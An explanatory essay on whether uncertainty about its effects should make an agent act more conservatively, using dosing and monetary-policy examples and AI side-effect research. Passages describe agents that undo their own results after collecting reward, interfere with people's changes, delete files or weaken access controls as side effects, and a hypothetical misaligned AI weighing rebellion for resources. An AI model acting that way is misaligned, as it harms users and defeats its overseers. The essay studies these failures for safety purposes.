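# Whether uncertainty about the strength of its effects should make an AI agent more conservative

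## What it means to be conservative, and where uncertainty enters a decision

An agent often does not know how strongly its actions will affect an outcome. A doctor who raises a dose knows how far blood pressure falls per milligram in the average patient, but not in this particular patient. A central bank knows that raising interest rates lowers inflation, but has only rough estimates of how much. Both must decide how large a change to make while uncertain how large its effect will be.

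Whether doubt about its own effects is a reason for an agent to hold back depends on what exactly it is unsure of and on how it counts its losses. A common answer is that it should do less. The economist William Brainard gave this answer a formal basis in 1967, and Alan Blinder, commenting as a central banker, turned it into the rule of thumb that a policymaker should work out the right response while ignoring the uncertainty, "and then do less". Blinder thought the principle extremely wise but, as *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) notes, he also admitted that it is not robust. That paper uses a small model of the Australian economy and finds that uncertainty about the model's parameters can call for larger responses to most types of shock.

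AI safety researchers have approached this question by studying side effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't penalize this. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can hardly add one for everything else the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the current state of the world may already reflect human preferences. One remedy they suggested was an agent that stays uncertain about its own reward function and assumes that random changes are more likely to be bad than good, which could give it a reason to avoid large effects. The problem persists in current systems. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) deals with coding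 agents that complete a harmless request but delete unrelated files or weaken access controls along the way. It calls this "harmful success", and the apparent success makes the damage easier to miss.

### Conservative relative to what

An action is conservative if it is closer to a baseline than the action the agent would take if it were certain. The baseline is usually doing nothing or keeping the status quo, and the size of an action is its distance from that baseline. Martin and Salmon (1999), in *Should Uncertain Monetary Policy-Makers Do Less?*, similarly call an interest-rate response conservative if it moves the rate less far from its neutral level than the best response would if the only uncertainty were about outside shocks. They distinguish this from gradualism, which spreads a response over time, and from caution, which makes the total response smaller. A central bank that makes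 half of a rate change now and the other half next quarter is gradual but not cautious.

The choice of baseline can reverse the effect of uncertainty on a conservative decision. Suppose a patient takes 20 mg of a drug, and the doctor would lower the dose to 15 mg if certain of its effect. A conservative doctor who is uncertain would choose a dose closer to the baseline, perhaps 18 mg if the baseline is the current dose, or 12 mg if it is no drug at all. Both baselines are natural, since "doing nothing" can mean either keeping the prescription unchanged or stopping the drug.

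AI researchers ran into this ambiguity when they tried to penalise agents for changing the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) sets out three candidate baselines. The starting state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, the inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. All three have known faults. The starting state baseline gives an agent an incentive to undo changes that people make, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. Under the inaction baseline, the agent may finish its task, collect the reward and then reverse the result, because the reversal brings the world closer to the one in which it never acted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative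 Side Effects* (2021) calls this offsetting. The stepwise baseline removes that incentive but, according to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), it may predispose agents to inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act".

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* points out that inaction baselines do not always represent safe policies. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, for which suddenly stopping may be far from passive. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports Kosoy's proposal to compare an agent instead with one that always delegates to a human. A conservative action, then, is one that stays near the chosen baseline, so it is dangerous if the baseline is dangerous.

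### A gap of 10

A small numerical example makes the question exact. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 10 points above its target. The doctor can add *a* units to the present dose, and each added unit lowers the pressure by θ points. The loss, a number that is larger the worse the outcome, is

(y − θa)²

Here y = 10 is the gap to close and *a* is the size of the action, with a = 0 as the baseline of leaving the dose alone. The effect strength, θ (theta), is how much the outcome changes for each unit of action. The action closes θa of the gap, so y − θa remains. The quadratic loss is the square of this remaining gap, so a gap of 2 gives a loss of 4, a gap of 4 gives a loss of 16, and overshooting by 2 gives the same loss as falling 2 short.

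The doctor does not know θ for this patient but knows how it varies between patients. In the simplest version, θ is 0.5 for half of them and 1.5 for the other half. Its mean (the average weighted by probability) is 1, its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.25, and its standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.5. Under a quadratic loss, any other distribution with the same mean and standard deviation leads to the same choice.

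The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, again weighted by probability. If the doctor adds 4 units, the drug closes either 2 or 6 points of the gap. That leaves 8 or 4 points, with losses of 64 or 16, so the expected loss is 40. Martin and Salmon rely on the fact that the expected value of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, which gives the same figure. The mean remaining gap is 6 points, which contributes 36, and its variance contributes another 4.

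If θ were certain to be 1, adding 10 units would close the gap and the loss would be zero. This is therefore the certainty-equivalent action, meaning the best action if the agent replaces every unknown with its expected value.

Choosing by expected value means taking the action with the lowest expected loss. Choosing for the worst case, or minimax, means taking the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Minimax requires no probabilities, as Barlevy explains in *Policymaking under uncertainty*.

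### Disturbances, effect strength and objective weights

Blood pressure also drifts for reasons unrelated to the drug. If this drift is ε, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of, say, 3 points, the loss becomes (10 + ε − θa)². Uncertainty about such disturbances is additive because they shift the outcome by the same amount whatever the agent does.

Uncertainty about θ is multiplicative, so a larger action has a wider spread of possible outcomes. Two extra units lower the pressure by 1 or 3 points, while ten lower it by 5 or 15.

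The agent may also be unsure of an objective weight, the number that sets how much one goal or harm counts relative to the others. Suppose the drug causes dizziness, and the harm grows with the square of the added dose. The loss is then (10 − θa)² + wa², where *w* is the weight on dizziness. A doctor could know exactly what the drug will do to this patient and still not know *w*, and more blood pressure readings would not help. The same can be true of the vase in the robot's path. The robot may correctly predict that the vase will break, but its objective doesn't specify how bad that would be.

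The table isolates each uncertainty by holding everything else fixed, with θ = 1 wherever it is not the unknown.

| Uncertainty about | Loss | Standard deviation of the remaining gap at a = 2 | The same at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances (additive) | (10 + ε − a)² | 3 | 3 |
| Effect strength (multiplicative) | (10 − θa)² | 1 | 5 |
| Objective weight | (10 − a)² + wa² | 0 | 0 |

The formula also matters for choosing the baseline. At a = 0 the unknown θ drops out, so the model assumes that the agent's ignorance of its own effects does no harm at the baseline. A doctor who has watched a patient on the present dose for a year knows what that dose does, but not what would happen if the patient stopped. The present dose is therefore the right zero point, even though stopping sounds more like doing nothing. The neutral interest rate plays the same role in Martin and Salmon's model, where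 the policy-maker becomes less sure of the effect the further the real rate moves from neutral. An AI agent's "do nothing" command may not have this property, as the robot with the heavy box shows.

### When uncertainty changes nothing

With additive uncertainty alone, the best action is the same as under certainty. Herbert Simon published this certainty-equivalence result in 1956, and Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gave a version of it a year later. It requires a quadratic loss and a linear model, meaning one in which the outcome changes in proportion to the action. Let θ = 1, and let ε have mean zero and variance σ². Writing E for the expected value, the proof takes two lines:

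E[(10 + ε − a)²] = (10 − a)² + σ²

σ² does not contain *a*, so the expected loss is smallest at a = 10.

The equation uses the shortcut from above, the square of the mean plus the variance. With a standard deviation of 3, the variance is 9, so adding 10 units has an expected loss of 9, and adding 8 or 12 has an expected loss of 13. More noise raises all three losses equally, so their order does not change. Barlevy attributes this to the absence of any asymmetry, since this kind of disturbance makes the outcome just as volatile under a timid policy as under a bold one, and timidity therefore has no benefit. The agent should still use what it knows about the average disturbance. If ε had a mean of 2 instead of zero, the best action would be 12.

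Theil's note covers the harder case of an agent that acts in several periods and can base each action on the information available by then. The best first-period action is again the one the agent would choose if every unknown equaled its mean. Theil later credited Simon with this theorem in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, and added that the agent can do the same in the second period, because that period has by then become the first. Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe the general procedure as two separate steps. The agent solves the problem as if it knew the future, then inserts its best forecasts into the solution. Noise makes the agent worse off but doesn't change its decision rule.

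QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a teaching page, checks this numerically for a system in which 90% of any deviation carries over to the next period. As the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 3, the best rule still offsets about 52% of the current deviation, while the expected loss grows with the square of that standard deviation. Estimated models behave the same way. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, cites a model of the euro area in which noisy measurements raised the loss from 1.03 to 1.60 but left the best rule unchanged, except that it had to act on estimates of the economy's state.

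The theorem's conditions are hard to meet, however. One, given in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), is that the policy-maker knows the structure of the economy, which few real agents do. Vansteenberghe lists three cases where the theorem fails: when the agent follows a simplified rule, when it reacts to raw data instead of good estimates, and when it is uncertain about the strength of its effects. In the blood pressure example, this last kind of uncertainty replaces the constant σ² with 0.25a², which is zero if the doctor leaves the dose alone and 25 if the doctor adds the full 10 units. Because the variance now depends on *a*, the second line of the proof no longer holds, and the best action falls below 10, as Brainard showed.

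## Why an uncertain effect strength shrinks the best action

An agent that is unsure of θ has to weigh how far the outcome will be from the target on average against how widely it will vary around that average. A larger action brings the average outcome closer to the target, up to a point, but increases the spread. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, calculated the best compromise for a government steering an economy, and the same calculation applies to the doctor.

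### The derivation

Write μ (mu) for the mean of θ and, from here on, σ² for its variance, so that μ = 1 and σ² = 0.25 in the example. The remaining gap, y − θa, has a mean of y − μa. Its variance is σ²a², because multiplying an uncertain quantity by *a* multiplies its variance by a². The expected loss is the square of the mean plus the variance:

E[(y − θa)²] = (y − μa)² + σ²a²

The best action is the one at which the slope of this expression is zero:

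−2μ(y − μa) + 2σ²a = 0

a = μy / (μ² + σ²)

For the doctor this comes to 10/1.25, so the best choice is to add 8 units instead of 10. The expected loss is then 20, with 4 from the average miss and 16 from the variance. Adding the full 10 units would give an expected loss of 25.

The doctor should miss the target on purpose because, near 10 units, the average miss is so small that its square hardly matters, while a small cut in the dose removes a lot of variance. Cutting the dose from 10 to 9 adds 1 to the squared miss and takes 4.75 off the variance. Cutting it from 9 to 8 adds 3 and takes off 4.25. Cutting it to 7 would add 5 and take off only 3.75, so the doctor should stop at 8. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019), in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, describe a central bank in the same position. It accepts that inflation will probably end up somewhat off target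 in order to make the outcome more predictable.

The smaller dose does not help every patient. A weak responder (θ = 0.5) keeps a gap of 6 instead of 5, so the loss rises from 25 to 36. A strong responder (θ = 1.5) overshoots by 2 instead of 5, so the loss falls from 25 to 4. Both patients still do better than with no change in dose, which gives a loss of 100. In *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics*, Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) show more generally that if an action beats doing nothing under a quadratic loss, so does any fraction of it.

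The best dose is also an average of the doses the doctor would give if each patient's θ were known, weighted by how much a dosing error matters for that patient. Those ideal doses are 20 units for weak responders and 6.67 for strong responders. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that the loss can be written as θ²(y/θ − a)², the squared error in the dose multiplied by θ². An error of one unit therefore adds nine times as much loss for a strong responder (2.25) as for a weak one (0.25), and averaging the two ideal doses with these weights gives 8 again. A simple average gives 13.3, which is more than 10 and might suggest that uncertainty is a reason to do more, but it wrongly treats all dosing errors as equally bad.

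How much the agent should hold back depends only on σ/μ, the standard deviation of θ relative to its mean. The best action is the certainty-equivalent action divided by 1 + (σ/μ)². In the table, μ is 1 and the gap is 10.

| Standard deviation of θ | Best action | Average remaining gap | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 9.41 | 0.59 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
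| 2 | 2 | 8 | 80 |

The reduction depends on the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, so moderate uncertainty has little effect. If the standard deviation of the effect strength is a quarter of its mean, the agent should do only 6% less. It should halve its action when the two are equal.

The same ratio determines how useful a drug or a policy is. Brainard concluded that a change in the economy affects how well a policy works through both the expected size of the response and its predictability. Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points per unit on average, with a standard deviation of 2. It is twice as strong as the old drug on average, but at its best dose of 2.5 units the expected loss is 50, compared with 20 for the old drug at its best dose.

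Brainard was not the first to derive the rule. Montiel Olea and colleagues trace it to the economist Walter Fisher and credit Brainard with making it popular in economics, while statisticians often attribute it to a 1971 book by Arnold Zellner. Fisher's *Estimation in the Linear Decision Model* (1961; journal version 1962) treats the problem as one of estimation and shows that the best estimates for making a decision differ from the usual ones and depend on what the decision-maker values. For instance, the doctor could keep the simple formula y/θ and still get the best dose, 8 units, by entering 1.25 for θ, even though 1.25 is too high as a prediction of the average response.

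### The variance as a charge on action

The variance term σ²a² has the same form as the dizziness term wa² from the earlier example, so uncertainty about effect strength changes the best action exactly as a penalty of σ² per squared unit of action would. For example, a doctor who is certain that θ = 1, but counts a harm of 0.25 for every squared unit of added dose, minimizes (10 − a)² + 0.25a² and also chooses 8.

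This penalty is small for small actions and grows quickly. The first unit of dose adds 0.25 and the tenth adds 4.75. If the average effect is not zero, increasing the dose slightly from a = 0 closes part of the gap and adds almost no penalty, so uncertainty about θ alone can never make doing nothing the best choice.

The charge also adds to any real harm from acting. If the drug does cause dizziness with a weight of 0.25, and the doctor is also unsure of θ, the total charge is 0.5 and the best dose falls to 6.67. If the doctor then learns that this patient's θ is exactly 1, the part from uncertainty disappears and the best dose rises to 8, but the charge for dizziness remains.

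Someone who sees only the chosen dose cannot tell these motives apart. Dupraz and colleagues make a related point by multiplying the variance in the central bank's loss by a number δ (delta). In the running example, the best action becomes 10/(1 + 0.25δ), which is 10 if δ is 0, 8 if δ is 1 and 5 if δ is 4. A bank that chooses 5 may have a high δ because it dislikes risk, or it may count variance in the ordinary way (δ = 1) and believe that the standard deviation of θ is 1.

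### "Do less" as advice

Alan Blinder made the practical case for caution while he was vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve. In *The Strategy of Monetary Policy*, a speech to a business audience, Blinder (1995) said that some changes in interest rates had had larger effects than others, and that nobody could know whether the next one's effect would be above or below average. He advised caution: "Don't oversteer the ship." He also rejected waiting until inflation was visible, because a change in rates takes two to three years to have a large effect on it. His advice to be cautious concerns the size of the response, so a central bank can follow it and still act early.

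According to Dupraz and colleagues, Blinder was responsible for the current interpretation of Brainard's result as a reason for "doing less", and his later book on central banking made the result widely known to policymakers in the 1990s. They quote a recent version of the idea from Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who said in 2019 that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Blinder called the idea the conservatism principle. Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, called it the principle of attenuation, and attenuation is now the usual term for choosing a smaller action than the certainty-equivalent one because of uncertainty.

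Econlib's *The Hulk's Hands* (2013) defends the rule by arguing that experts know a good deal about small adjustments, whether to blood pressure or to an economy, and much less about large ones. This is often true, but it is an assumption about what the agent knows. Barlevy complains that people sometimes cite Brainard's result as a general rule for any kind of uncertainty, although Brainard was careful to limit it. Brainard's own paper contains a case in which the advice reverses.

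### When the effect varies with the disturbance

The derivation assumed that θ has nothing to do with the other things that move the outcome. Suppose instead that the drug works best in patients whose blood pressure is about to rise. The gap is 10 + ε, where ε is the drift with a mean of zero, and θ and ε tend to be high together. Their covariance, Cov(θ, ε), measures this tendency: it is the average of the product of their deviations from their means. The expected loss becomes

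(y − μa)² + σ²a² − 2a·Cov(θ, ε) + Var(ε)

and the best action is

a = (μy + Cov(θ, ε)) / (μ² + σ²)

With μ = 1, σ² = 0.25 and y = 10, the best action is larger than the certainty-equivalent action of 10 once the covariance exceeds 2.5. Choosing a larger action because of uncertainty is called anti-attenuation.

Suppose pressure drifts up by 6 points and θ is 1.5 for half the patients, while pressure drifts down by 6 points and θ is 0.5 for the other half. The covariance is 3, so the best dose is 10.4 units. That dose lowers pressure by 15.6 points in the strong responders, who need a drop of 16, and by 5.2 points in the weak responders, who need a drop of 4. The expected loss is 0.8. Adding 8 units, which was best before, would now have an expected loss of 8 because the patients with the most to gain would get too little. If the drug instead works worst where the gap is largest, the covariance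 is −3 and the best dose drops to 5.6 units.

These results follow because the attenuated action, as Dupraz and colleagues describe it, lies between the action that hits the target on average and the action that gives the outcome the smallest variance. Without any covariance, the variance is smallest at a = 0, and the best action is four-fifths of the way from 0 to 10, at 8. With a covariance of 3, the variance is smallest at a = 12, where the drug's uneven effect cancels the uneven drift. The best action is then four-fifths of the way from 12 to 10, at 10.4.

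A reversal needs large disturbances as well as a strong correlation. The covariance of two quantities cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. If the drift has a standard deviation of 3, as before, the covariance is at most 1.5 and the best dose at most 9.2. In this example, correlation can raise the best dose above 10 only if the standard deviation of the drift is more than 5, half the size of the gap.

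Central banks have a reason to expect such a correlation. Interest rates affect inflation by changing demand, and many shocks also reach inflation through demand. Dupraz and colleagues note that a bank unsure how strongly demand moves inflation is therefore unsure of both its own effect and the shock's. Call this unknown strength κ (kappa), the shock to demand *v*, and the interest rate *r*, and let *b* be the known amount by which each unit of *r* lowers demand. If the public expects inflation to be on target, inflation misses the target by κ(*v* − *br*). Setting *r* to *v*/*b* makes the miss zero whatever κ is, so the bank should respond in full, as if it were certain of κ. Dupraz and colleagues leave this case out of their main model to study the conditions most favorable to attenuation. The case is still important for an agent deciding how cautious to be, because uncertainty about how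 much a problem matters differs from uncertainty about how well the remedy works, even when both appear as an uncertain θ.

### Several instruments

An instrument, in economics, is anything the agent can adjust to move the outcome, such as a dose or an interest rate. An agent that knows its instruments' effects needs only one instrument to hit one target. Brainard found that an agent uncertain about those effects should generally use all its instruments, even for a single target.

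Suppose the doctor can add a second drug. Its effect per unit also has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and it varies between patients independently of the first drug's effect. If the doctor adds a₁ units of one and a₂ of the other, the expected loss is

(10 − a₁ − a₂)² + 0.25a₁² + 0.25a₂²

If the drugs' effects were certain, any split adding up to 10 units would work equally well. When they are uncertain, an even split is best because the expected loss from uncertainty grows with the square of each dose, so two moderate doses add less loss than one large one. The doctor should add 4.44 units of each drug, or 8.89 in total, compared with 8 when only one is available. The expected loss falls from 20 to 11.11. With four such drugs the best total is 9.41, and with ten it is 9.76. An agent with more instruments should use each one less but act more strongly overall, because their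 independent errors partly cancel.

A less predictable instrument is still worth using to some extent. If the second drug's standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, the best doses are 6.67 of the predictable drug and 1.67 of the other. The total is 8.33 and the expected loss is 16.67, which is lower than with the predictable drug alone.

All this changes if the same patients respond strongly to both drugs, perhaps because their bodies clear both slowly. The general rule in Montiel Olea and colleagues covers this case by including the covariances between effects as well as their variances. For two drugs with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c, the expected loss is

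(10 − a₁ − a₂)² + σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + 2c·a₁a₂

When the drugs are equally variable and their effects always move together, the best total dose is 8 units, just as with one drug, so having a second drug is no reason to give a larger total dose. If a patient's response to one drug is always high when the response to the other is low, the doctor can add 5 units of each and be certain of closing the gap.

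Correlation can also make the agent use one instrument more than it would under certainty. Suppose the predictable drug's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, the unpredictable drug's has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8, so that c = 0.4. The best plan is then to add 11.11 units of the predictable drug and reduce the other by 2.78 units from its present dose. A patient who responds too strongly to the first drug also tends to respond strongly to the second, so reducing the second offsets some of the excess. The expected loss is again 16.67.

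Uncertainty leads the doctor to give more of the predictable drug, but the expected combined effect is 8.33 points, still short of 10. A shortfall occurs with any number of instruments, however their effects correlate with each other, as long as those effects don't correlate with the disturbance and some risk remains. Under these conditions, "do less" is sound advice about the total effect, but it can be wrong about any single instrument.

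### What the result needs

Besides independence from the disturbance, the formula requires a baseline whose effect the agent knows. Uncertainty shifts the best choice toward the action the agent understands best, which may not be the current one. Suppose the patient has just switched to the present dose after years on a dose 15 units higher. The doctor knows how the old dose works but is guessing about the effects of lower doses. If adding a units gives an outcome variance of 0.25(a − 15)², the best choice is to add 11 units, one more than under certainty.

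It can be hard to say which action is best understood. Dupraz and colleagues show this with two versions of the same demand equation. The central bank is surest of its effects when the short-term interest rate is at its normal level in one version, and when the long-term rate is at its normal level in the other. Keeping the long-term rate normal may require a short-term rate well away from its own normal level. They consider the long-term version more natural because demand depends on the whole expected path of rates.

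The derivation also assumes that the agent's caution does not change the gap. A doctor's reputation for small doses does not raise a patient's blood pressure, but inflation may rise if the public expects a timid central bank. In the model that Dupraz and colleagues use, with the numbers of the running example, the public foresees a shock that will raise inflation 10 points above target, and the bank plans to offset 8 of them. The public expects the remaining 2, and this expectation adds 2 points to inflation. The bank now faces a gap of 12, offsets 9.6 and leaves 2.4, which the public also expects. The process settles at a gap of 12.5, of which the bank offsets 10.

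The bank ends up acting as strongly as it would have under certainty, but inflation is still 2.5 points too high. If it had ignored its uncertainty from the start, it would have taken the same action and hit the target on average. Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. They conclude that society would do better to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does, unless every shock comes as a surprise. The weaker response is still right for shocks that nobody foresees.

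Brainard's model contains a single decision, so the agent can't correct its action later or learn from the result. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends it to several periods and finds that the agent should in general adjust gradually.

Finally, the result requires a target that the agent can overshoot and a loss that treats overshooting and undershooting alike. Squaring the error meets both conditions and also brings σ² into the calculation. If each further point of reduction in blood pressure were equally valuable and blood pressure could never be too low, the loss would be 10 − θa and its expected value 10 − μa, so the variance of θ would not affect the dose.

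## How the shape of the losses decides the direction

The doctor's best dose fell from 10 units to 8 because the loss was the square of the remaining gap. With a different loss, the same uncertainty can leave the best dose at 10 or push it higher. *Increasing risk II* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1971) gives a general test for the direction of the change.

### What counts as more uncertainty

The test compares two distributions of θ that have the same mean, one riskier than the other. In *Increasing Risk*, the first part of the same work, Rothschild and Stiglitz define the riskier distribution as one that can be produced from the other by mean-preserving spreads. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution outward on both sides without changing the mean. If every patient has θ = 1, moving half of them to 0.5 and half to 1.5 is such a spread. Moving the two groups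 further, to 0.25 and 1.75, is another.

A distribution can have the same mean as another and a larger variance without being a spread of it. Suppose θ is 0.7 for nine patients in ten and 3.7 for the tenth. The mean is still 1, and the variance is 0.81, compared with 0.25 in the usual example. But no series of spreads leads from the usual example to this one, because spreads can't raise the weakest response, which here has risen from 0.5 to 0.7. A doctor with a quadratic loss considers only the mean and variance, and would cut the dose from 8 units to 5.5 because the variance is larger. A doctor who must close the gap in every patient would also give less, but because the weakest patients respond more strongly and now need 14.3 units instead of 20.

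### The test

The payoff V(θ, a) is the loss with its sign reversed, and the marginal payoff is what the agent gains from a slightly larger action. At the best action, the marginal payoff averages zero over all values of θ, so the gains from a slightly larger action in some cases exactly offset the losses in others. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, states that more variability in θ raises the best action if the marginal payoff is convex in θ, lowers it if the marginal payoff is concave, and leaves it unchanged if the marginal payoff is linear.

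A convex curve bends upward, so its average over two points is higher than its value halfway between them. If the marginal payoff is convex in θ, spreading out θ therefore raises the average marginal payoff above zero at the old best action, and the agent gains by doing more. If it is concave, the average falls below zero and the agent gains by doing less. This assumes that the marginal payoff falls as the action grows, as it does in the examples here.

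Under the quadratic loss, the marginal payoff is 2θ(10 − θa), which is concave in θ. At a dose of 10, it is zero for a patient with θ = 1, 5 for a weak responder and −15 for a strong one. The average of the last two is −5, so the doctor should cut the dose. At a dose of 8, those two values are 6 and −6, which average to zero.

Now suppose that each point of reduction is worth the same, and that the dose has a known cost of a²/20. The payoff is θa − a²/20 and the marginal payoff is θ − a/10, which is linear in θ, so the best dose is 10 units whatever the spread. Larger doses still have a wider range of outcomes, but that is a reason to give less only if the shape of the payoff makes it one, and here it does not.

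### When falling short is the worse error

High blood pressure may be more dangerous than low blood pressure. Suppose the doctor multiplies the squared gap by *k* whenever the patient ends up above the target, and leaves it as it is when the patient ends up below. A doctor who knew that θ was 1 would give 10 units for any *k*. With θ at 0.5 or 1.5, the best dose is

a = (5k + 15) / (0.25k + 2.25)

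The best dose is 8 if both errors count equally, and about 7.1 if overshooting is three times as bad as falling short. If falling short is three times as bad instead, the best dose is 10, the same as under certainty, and if it is worse than that, uncertainty makes the doctor give more. When falling short counts more than overshooting, the marginal payoff bends upward at the point where a shortfall turns into an overshoot and downward everywhere else. Because it is neither concave nor convex throughout, the doctor has to average it over the possible strengths of the effect to find out whether uncertainty raises or lowers the best dose.

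| Payoff | Marginal payoff at a = 10, weak responder | The same, strong responder | Average | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap, both errors equal | 5 | −15 | −5 | 8 |
| Linear benefit, known cost | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Squared gap, falling short nine times as bad | 45 | −15 | 15 | 13.3 |

A threshold takes this asymmetry to its limit. Suppose the doctor must close the whole gap with 95% probability, overshooting costs nothing, and θ has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation *s*. Ninety-five percent of a normal distribution lies above the point 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so the smallest sufficient dose is

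a = 10 / (1 − 1.645s)

The required dose is 10 units under certainty, 17 at a standard deviation of 0.25 and 56 at 0.5. Above about 0.61, no dose is enough, because more than 5% of patients respond in the wrong direction and a larger dose only makes those patients worse.

An action of 56 units is sensible only if overshooting does no harm. Under quadratic loss, it would have an expected loss of about 2,900, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The figure of 56 also depends on the assumption that θ follows a bell curve. If θ can only be 0.5 or 1.5, which gives the same standard deviation of 0.5, then 20 units close the gap in everyone. Whether uncertainty calls for a larger or smaller action also depends on the required probability. A doctor who needs only a 40% chance of reaching the target can use 8.9 units at a standard deviation of 0.5, because a wider spread makes an unusually strong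 effect more likely.

### Risk aversion and prudence

People who dislike risk don't always stake less when returns become riskier. Suppose an investor has 20 units of money, spends some this year, puts the rest into a venture that pays θ per unit, and lives on the proceeds next year. The table shows the best investment for three ways of valuing an amount of spending *c*. All three make the investor risk-averse, because each additional unit of spending is worth less than the one before.

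| Value of spending c | Best investment if θ = 1 | Best investment if θ = 0.5 or 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| √c | 10 | 9.65 |
| log c | 10 | 10 |
| −1/c | 10 | 10.72 |

Riskier returns make the venture less attractive per unit invested, but they also make a bad year worse, and money is worth most in a bad year. For the investor in the last row, the second effect is stronger. The marginal payoff of investing is 1/(θa²) minus the value of spending the money now, which is convex in θ. An investor who can also choose a safe asset has another way to protect next year's spending, and with logarithmic utility always moves money out of the venture when its returns become riskier.

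Kimball calls the second motive prudence, the tendency to prepare for uncertainty, as opposed to risk aversion, the wish to avoid it. Risk aversion depends on how quickly the value of an extra unit of spending falls as a person gets richer, while prudence depends on the curvature of that extra unit's value. If v(c) is the value of spending c, the standard measure of risk aversion is −v″/v′ and Kimball's measure of prudence is −v‴/v″.

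Prudence also explains why people save more when their income is uncertain. Suppose the investor with v = −1/c can store money safely. If next year's income is certain to be zero, the best amount to save is 10 units. If it is equally likely to be 5 or −5 units, the best amount is about 11.5. A certain loss of about 3 units of next year's income would raise saving by the same amount. Kimball's approximation for this loss, prudence times half the variance, gives 3.3.

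A quadratic function has a third derivative of zero and therefore no prudence. Kimball points out that this explains certainty equivalence, because adding a risk with mean zero leaves the expected value of an extra unit unchanged. The doctor could ignore random drift in blood pressure only because the loss was quadratic. When the loss has another shape, even additive uncertainty can call for a larger action.

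### Doubt about the harm

So far θ has been the strength of the remedy. Suppose it is instead the strength of the harm, and that each unit of action removes exactly one of 10 units of the harm's cause but adds to the loss, so that an action of size a adds a². The total loss is θ²(10 − a)² + a². If θ is certain to be 1, the best action is 5. If its mean stays at 1, the best action rises to 5.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and to 6.7 with a standard deviation of 1. The variance now adds to the expected loss in proportion to the square of the units left in place, so the agent can reduce its risk by doing more. As the variance grows without limit, the best action approaches 10, whereas in Brainard's case it approaches zero.

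Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, made a much stronger argument of this kind. The uncertain multiplier in climate policy is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman estimated from 22 studies that it has a 5% chance of exceeding 7°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 10°C. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from permafrost and other soils. In his formula the warming is 1.2/(1 − *g*), where *g* is the strength of the feedbacks, so a small increase in *g* has a large effect when *g* is already close to 1. Adding 0.067 to *g* turns 7°C into 11.5°C and 10°C into 22.6°C. Weitzman settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and admitted that these estimates were extremely crude.

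A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about catastrophes tends to have a fat tail, because past experience provides little evidence about events outside its range. In his model, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, and under ordinary cost-benefit analysis people should give up almost anything now to protect the future. To get a finite answer, he limited how bad a catastrophe can be, using something like the monetary value that governments place on a human life, but for civilization as a whole. He concluded that climate policy should be treated more like insurance against catastrophe.

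The economist William Nordhaus criticized the result, and Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). The main objection is that the infinity appears only when a fat tail is combined with strong risk aversion. It disappears with any limit on the loss, and the recommended effort then depends on the size of that limit, which nobody can measure. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the recommended effort but not its direction, since doubt about the harm raised the best level of action in the small example above without any fat tail. The direction could change if the remedy's own effects were poorly understood, because doing more would then add one risk while reducing another.

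### Building an AI that is averse to risk

Developers may be able to choose the curvature of an AI agent's objective. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each additional dollar or unit of computing power is worth less to them than the last. This is a safeguard in case an AI turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. The aim is for such an AI to prefer a modest payment for cooperating over a chance of gaining vast resources by rebelling.

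The proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α, the degree of risk aversion, is 0.01 in Forethought's main example. This is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that the AI's attitude to a given bet stays the same as it gets richer. The AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Because utility can never exceed 1, and $394 already gives 0.98, the AI would also choose a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of controlling the universe. Forethought calculates that a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough to buy its cooperation.

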